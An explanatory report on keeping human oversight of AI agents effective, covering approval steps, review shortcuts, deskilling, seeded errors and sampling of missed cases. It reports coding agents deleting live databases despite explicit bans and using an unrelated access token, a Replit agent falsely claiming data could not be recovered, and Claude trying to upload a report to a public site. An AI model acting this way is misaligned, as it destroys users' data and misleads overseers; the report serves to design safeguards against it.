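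The developers rarely watched their agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers handed over small tasks, which in ordinary production work often took a minute or less. The developers noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer had to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

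Longer tasks seem to need more human attention while they run. OpenAI grouped its researchers' agent tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish between rescuing a failing task and supplying a missing detail, and it excludes tasks that failed, but it is still a good reason to plan checks partway through a long task. The need may be shrinking. Anthropic reports that interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled.

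The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "just run wild" on demonstrations. Reviewing an agent's code is slow because the reviewer didn't write it. After asking for a correction, the reviewer has to read everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts too.

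### Shortcuts in review

Faced with more code than they could read, the developers took four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier.

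Passed tests are better evidence than a plausible summary, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Suppose an agent speeds up an invoice program by removing the check for duplicate payments. If each test uses a different invoice, all the tests will still pass. The agent may also have written the tests, which can then contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Several of the developers recognised this, and one said that people must take full responsibility for the test cases if nobody reads the code.

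One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers could catch a random error, but agents that run on similar models may make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair to the developers, but the researchers didn't measure how many errors the developers missed, so their study can't show which shortcuts are safe.

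The study has other limits. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most of the 17 worked at well-resourced technology firms. The researchers interviewed them in July and August 2025, when the developers were mostly giving agents small tasks. They also asked the developers what they did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fell into these four groups.

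### Why frequent approval requests weaken consent

An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's consent, but it gives no protection if that person approves without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requested actions were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They may find a plan easier to judge because it describes the whole task, though they will reject some plans because they prefer another method, not because the plan contains an error.

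Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether each action can go ahead.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
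| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped only six more dangerous commands than the automated check alone. The share that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

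The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than employees would, and a firm should not assume that its staff would catch only 13.6%. The decline during a session is more useful evidence, although people who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the experiment.

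The decline fits the earlier explanation of why people stop looking for errors they rarely see. Each harmless request takes time, interrupts the user's work and looks much like a dangerous one. Asking people to approve trivial actions can therefore make them worse at catching dangerous ones.

Some users turn off an agent's requests for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking before it runs commands on the computer. If a firm requires approval for every action, its workers may turn the requests off and approve none of them.

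In the earlier study by Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't step in much more often than new ones.

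The figures are inconclusive, because experienced users may be giving the agent harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to add technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the person has time to react.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this conclusion. Its data support the conclusion, but not removing approval for the few actions that could do lasting damage. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

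### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the software platform Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, although SaaStr had warned it eleven times in capital letters not to make any changes. The agent then claimed that nobody could recover the data, but SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

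The missing check was a technical barrier between the agent and the live data. The test and live versions of the app shared one database, and SaaStr could not enforce its ban on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" in a post that NDTV reproduces. The company then separated the two databases. According to Replit's documentation, development changes no longer directly modify live data. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

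A similar failure occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found a mismatch in login details during a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a code that works like a password) from an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, which was deleted within nine seconds.

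The car rental businesses Crane serves had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the next day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Crane and the hosting company, Railway, both confirmed to Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*) that the data have since been restored.

The agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced those rules. Railway's software carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. According to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

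Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS didn't know that a token for web addresses could delete its database.

Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything. The false claim about recovery in the Replit case is a reason to check an agent's account against logs and backups.

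Only protection that was in place before the agent started could have prevented these losses. Nobody can reliably interrupt a nine-second deletion, and by the time anyone reviews it, the data are gone.

### How to place approval steps

A firm can use these lessons to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's consent.

1. **List what the agent could do.** Include everything that its accounts, and any passwords or tokens within its reach, would allow. A list of assigned tasks would not have included deleting PocketOS's database.
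2. **Sort the actions.** For each one, ask whether the firm can undo it, how many people or systems a mistake would affect, and how sensitive the data are.
3. **Make actions reversible where possible.** The agent can work on a copy, save emails as drafts or schedule deletions for two days later. Backups need to be somewhere the agent can't reach.
4. **Choose a treatment.** Allow the action, log it for later checks, require approval, or forbid it.
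5. **Enforce the choice outside the agent.** Give it an account that can't take forbidden actions, and make sure that it can't complete an approval step by itself.
6. **Count the requests.** If the overseer can't read them all properly, go back to the third step before asking her to read faster.

For the agent that handles supplier invoices, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Data | Treatment |
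|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email to a supplier | Yes | None until someone sends it | Ordinary | Allow |
| Match an invoice to an order in the ledger | Yes | Accounts team | Internal | Log |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not once money has gone | All later payments to that supplier | Sensitive | Require approval |
| Send a contract to a new outside address | No | One outside recipient | Confidential | Require approval |
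| Delete the ledger or its backups | No | Whole firm | Confidential | Forbid |
| Send payroll files outside the firm | No | All staff | Restricted | Forbid |

It is best to consider first whether the firm can undo an action, because that determines whether a later check can still help. Actions that are easy to undo and stay inside the firm rarely need approval. Those that can't be undone usually do, and the firm should forbid the agent from taking them if a single mistake could harm the whole business. A person can still take a forbidden action through another account when there is a good reason.

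Whether an AI agent's action needs human approval may depend on its destination as well as its type. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A rule for uploads has to take account of the destination, because allowing all uploads would have let the report out, and requiring approval for all of them would have produced many pointless requests.

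An approval request should contain what the overseer needs to decide. The command that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and an overseer who saw only that command would have had little reason to refuse. A useful request would show that the volume holds live customer data, why the agent is trying to delete it, and whether the firm can recover the data. That information should come from the firm's own systems where possible, because the agent's description may be wrong.

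One approval request can cover several related actions. For example, an overseer could approve a plan to correct 40 ledger entries after seeing the full list, instead of approving each correction separately. The approval should cover only those 40 entries, since the plan doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. If the agent tries to change another entry, the system should stop it and request a new approval.

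The more approvals an agent requests, the less time the overseer has for each. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, which is the share in Anthropic's sample. If it asked only about those, it would make eight requests, which would take 24 minutes to review at three minutes each. Reviewing all 1,000 actions would take more than five and a half hours, even at 20 seconds each. An agent that mostly writes to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions, so a firm needs to measure the share for its own agents.

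An automated check can screen actions that a firm would otherwise only log, but it shouldn't replace approval for the most harmful ones, because it makes mistakes. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, the check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. The agent's confidence shouldn't decide which actions need approval either, although it decides which verdicts need review under READY, because an agent can be confident even when it is about to delete the wrong database.

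Finally, the firm has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. The safe default is for the agent to wait or move on to other work. If its actions keep getting blocked, a person should look at the task itself. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

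## How to keep oversight working over months and years

Oversight that works well in its first trial may work much worse a year later. By then the overseers may be tired or out of practice, or the tool or the cases it handles may have changed. The approval log can look the same throughout, so a firm has to test for each of these problems.

### Strain

The consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 workers at large American companies for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). The team uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI tools too much. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting a language model's text, put 14% more mental effort into their work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

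According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced brain fry, a kind of fatigue. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Among people with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

These findings come from workers' self-reports at one point in time. People who oversee a lot of AI may have had more demanding jobs to begin with, and the survey can't show whether strain builds up over months or makes overseers miss more errors. Rogelberg also describes a study that followed employees at a 200-person American technology firm for eight months and found that AI tools increased their workload and led to more burnout. However, that study covered AI use in general rather than oversight.

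Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support. A firm could also use the NASA questionnaire mentioned earlier to ask its overseers every month how demanding the work is, and look into any steady rise.

### Skill loss

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

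The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The patients in the two periods differed, although the fall remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The team had no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, which would help to settle this.

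Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with a change in patients or workload that affected every colonoscopy.

Margondai and colleagues also object that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. This is only half convincing. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, but the number of advanced adenomas didn't fall at all.

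A later Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It found no lasting drop in the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
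|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse once the tool was gone. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%.

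Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill loss may be temporary. Their reason is that they tested doctors after removing the tool, while the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. An overseer is more like the Polish doctors, because she uses the tool every week and has to manage without it when it fails, with no time to recover her skills first.

Most experiments outside medicine are about learning, so they matter more for future overseers than for experienced ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. Shen and Tamkin had software engineers learn to use a new code library, and those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later quiz. The experiment had only 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026). In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate results, but people later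 did worse without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that among their 211 participants, those who had previously worked with an AI assistant did better on unaided tests, and most of the gain remained a week later. But the gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it.

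*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. Participants in these studies chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may have chosen better ways of using it.

Workplace evidence is thinner. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes staff who used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment. About six months in, the researchers saw signs that staff were getting worse at planning by hand and at checking quality, but they tested this only informally, with a couple of planners. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), one recruiter described a team that ranked candidates badly after using an unreviewed, AI-written scoring guide. Some junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts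 of the job without AI, while others had used it to learn new skills.

Skill loss is plausible but unproven for experienced staff. The evidence is stronger for people who let AI do the work while they are still learning. A firm may still want to pay for some practice as insurance. In the economic model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), relying on AI raises output today but erodes the skill the firm will need when the AI fails. The paper cites Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

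In the file-screening example, each analyst could classify 20 files a month without the tool's output, which takes an hour at three minutes a file. This exercise keeps the analysts in practice and gives the firm a record of how well they do alone. How much practice is enough is still unknown.

### Changes in the tool or its cases

Gaube and colleagues warn of model drift, in which an AI system's performance gets worse over time. The supplier may also update the tool, or staff may start giving it kinds of files it has not processed before.

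Suppose the sales department adopts a new format for customer lists, which the tool reads badly. The tool then misses 40 restricted files a week instead of 10, which is a serious failure. But because it flags 30 fewer files, the analysts' queue shrinks from 484 files to 454, which looks to them like a slightly quieter week.

A firm can detect changes in the tool by running it on the same set of old files after every update and comparing the results. This wouldn't reveal the problem with the customer lists, because the old files don't include the new format. To find that problem, the firm needs a fresh sample of current files.

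Improvements to the AI tool can also cause trouble because, under the break-even rule, reviewers who work exactly as before may start adding more errors than they remove. The firm should therefore name someone who is told about every update and repeats the original trial after a major one.

### Designing a job people can keep doing

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, from October 2025, describes four workshops on what makes the work of oversight tolerable. Twelve people with grading experience oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each.

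Most of them started by regrading every test and comparing their marks with the AI's. They couldn't finish, and they found the work frustrating. Some felt bored, tired or useless, and several were unsure whether their job was to grade or to oversee. They then designed screens on paper that would have helped. Their experiences and proposals suggest changes to the file analysts' job:

| Feature | What happened in the workshops | What the firm could do for its analysts |
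|---|---|---|
| Variety | Rechecking simple answers was boring, while unusual or borderline ones were more interesting. | Rotate them between flagged files, second checks and files the tool let through. |
| Autonomy | Participants wanted to choose which tests to check and how. | Let them choose the order of the files and when to take breaks. |
| Feedback | Most groups added progress bars, and the researchers suggest showing how many AI errors an overseer has found. | Tell them each week which decisions were right and which were wrong. |
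| Visible purpose | A participant who set out to stop students failing unfairly had a better experience than others in the group. | Show them whose data a held file would have exposed. |

Overseers need limits on their freedom to choose what they check. Some participants proposed checking the tests that were easiest or most fun, and a file analyst with the same freedom might leave dull but dangerous files unread. Two groups also left out the button for accepting each grade because they felt tempted to regrade everything. A firm can let analysts organise their day but still assign some of their files at random.

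Participants also wanted contact with colleagues. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers. A weekly meeting about strange files would meet the same need and help staff learn how the tool fails.

The workshops involved students and researchers who did the task for 20 minutes, so the workshops can't show how people feel after a year of doing it. They also didn't test whether the new designs help people catch errors. But the proposals fit an established model of work design, and most are cheap. BCG's summary of its study adds that AI can spare workers emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks, so the firm could have the tool group near-identical files before an analyst sees them.

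### Seeded errors

A firm can test whether overseers still catch errors by putting known errors into their queue. Airports do this in baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then tells the screener which images were artificial.

The firm in the example could do it this way:

1. Collect files with known answers, including past errors and new kinds of file. Change the names and details so that nobody recognises them.
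2. Mark some restricted files as harmless and mix them into the let-through files that analysts check. These are the seeded errors.
3. Add files with known answers to the flagged queue too, both restricted and harmless. These show how often analysts release the wrong files.
4. Make sure that none of these files can leave the firm, whatever the analyst decides.
5. Tell analysts that the queue contains test files, but not which ones. Afterwards, show them what they missed and why it mattered.

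Five seeded errors a week take about 15 minutes to review. If the analysts catch 14 of the 20 errors seeded in the first four weeks, their measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. After 12 weeks, catching 42 of 60 would narrow that range to between 57% and 81%. A month's results can therefore reveal a collapse in checking but are too imprecise to judge an individual.

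The true catch rate is probably somewhat lower, because the test files make errors more common than usual.

### Override rates and review times

Managers may take a low override rate as a sign that the tool is good and the reviewers trust it. By itself it proves neither. In each of these cases, reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 outputs, an override rate of 2%:

| | Wrong outputs | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors after review |
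|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Good tool, reviewers who reject the wrong cases | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous. An analyst who released exactly the 294 harmless files among the 484 flagged would override the tool 61% of the time without making a mistake.

The firm needs to know the catch rate and the mistaken-override rate. It can estimate both from the test files and from a random sample of real decisions that a second person judges without seeing the first verdict. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, because those cases contain the uncaught errors.

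Software can easily record review times, but they are hard to interpret. An average of three minutes can hide a ten-second approval of a 40-page contract, so the firm should look at the shortest reviews as well as the average. If review times halve and the catch rate on seeded errors stays the same, the analysts have probably become more efficient, but if both fall, they are probably skimming. Comparing the two figures at the start and end of the day may show whether they are skimming because they are tired.

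### Sampling what the tool let through

Seeded errors measure how the overseers perform, but the firm can only learn how much the tool misses by checking real files. In the example, the tool lets 9,516 files through each week, and 10 of them are restricted. The firm doesn't know about those 10, so it has someone read a random sample of 300 of the files let through, and the reader finds no restricted ones.

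Finding no restricted files in a sample of 300 is weak reassurance. If 1% of the files were restricted, a sample that size would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the result can't rule out a rate of about 1%, or some 95 restricted files a week. When a sample has no misses, this limit can be estimated by dividing three by the number of files checked, which here also gives 1%.

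A random sample of 300 files has about a 73% chance of containing none of the 10 that really got through. A sample needs about 950 files to contain one of them on average. Reading that many takes almost 48 hours, and there is still about a 35% chance that the sample contains none.

The firm can get more from the same hours by adding up its results over time. Reading 100 random files a week takes five hours, and after 13 weeks without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to about 0.23%, or 22 files a week. This works only if the tool and the files stay much the same, so the firm should restart the count after a major change.

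The firm can also sample the files where misses are most likely. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,516 files go to new outside recipients, and these include 6 of the 10 misses. A random sample of 300 from this group would have about an 88% chance of including at least one miss, compared with 27% for a sample of 300 from all the files. A sample of only the riskiest files wouldn't give the overall miss rate, so the firm still needs a smaller random sample from the rest.

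### When to stop the tool, add people or remove a review

A firm should set its limits before it sees any results, or it may explain away a bad month.

The firm should **stop the tool** when a sample suggests that it is missing far more restricted files than the firm can accept. Finding three in a random sample of 300 would be a strong signal. If the tool were still missing only 10 files a week, this would happen by chance in about one sample in 300, and the best estimate would now be 95 missed files a week. Switching off a file-screening tool would let everything out, so the firm would instead block the affected kind of file until people could read those files. People could read one department's customer lists, but not all 10,000 files.

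A firm should add reviewers when the queue keeps growing while review times and the catch rate fall, or when overseers report rising strain for several months. It could also cut the work, for example by fixing whatever makes the tool flag the same harmless form every day. Extra reviewers won't help if the errors are in files that nobody sends to them.

**Removing a review** makes sense when it does more harm than good. Suppose 60 of the files flagged each week are payroll files, and only one of them is harmless. Analysts who recognise 90% of restricted files would wrongly release about six of the other 59 at the first check. The second check would stop most of those, but the two checks together would free only one harmless file.

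It would be safer to keep every flagged payroll file blocked and let senders appeal. Someone should still read a few of the blocked files each month, in case the tool starts flagging harmless ones.
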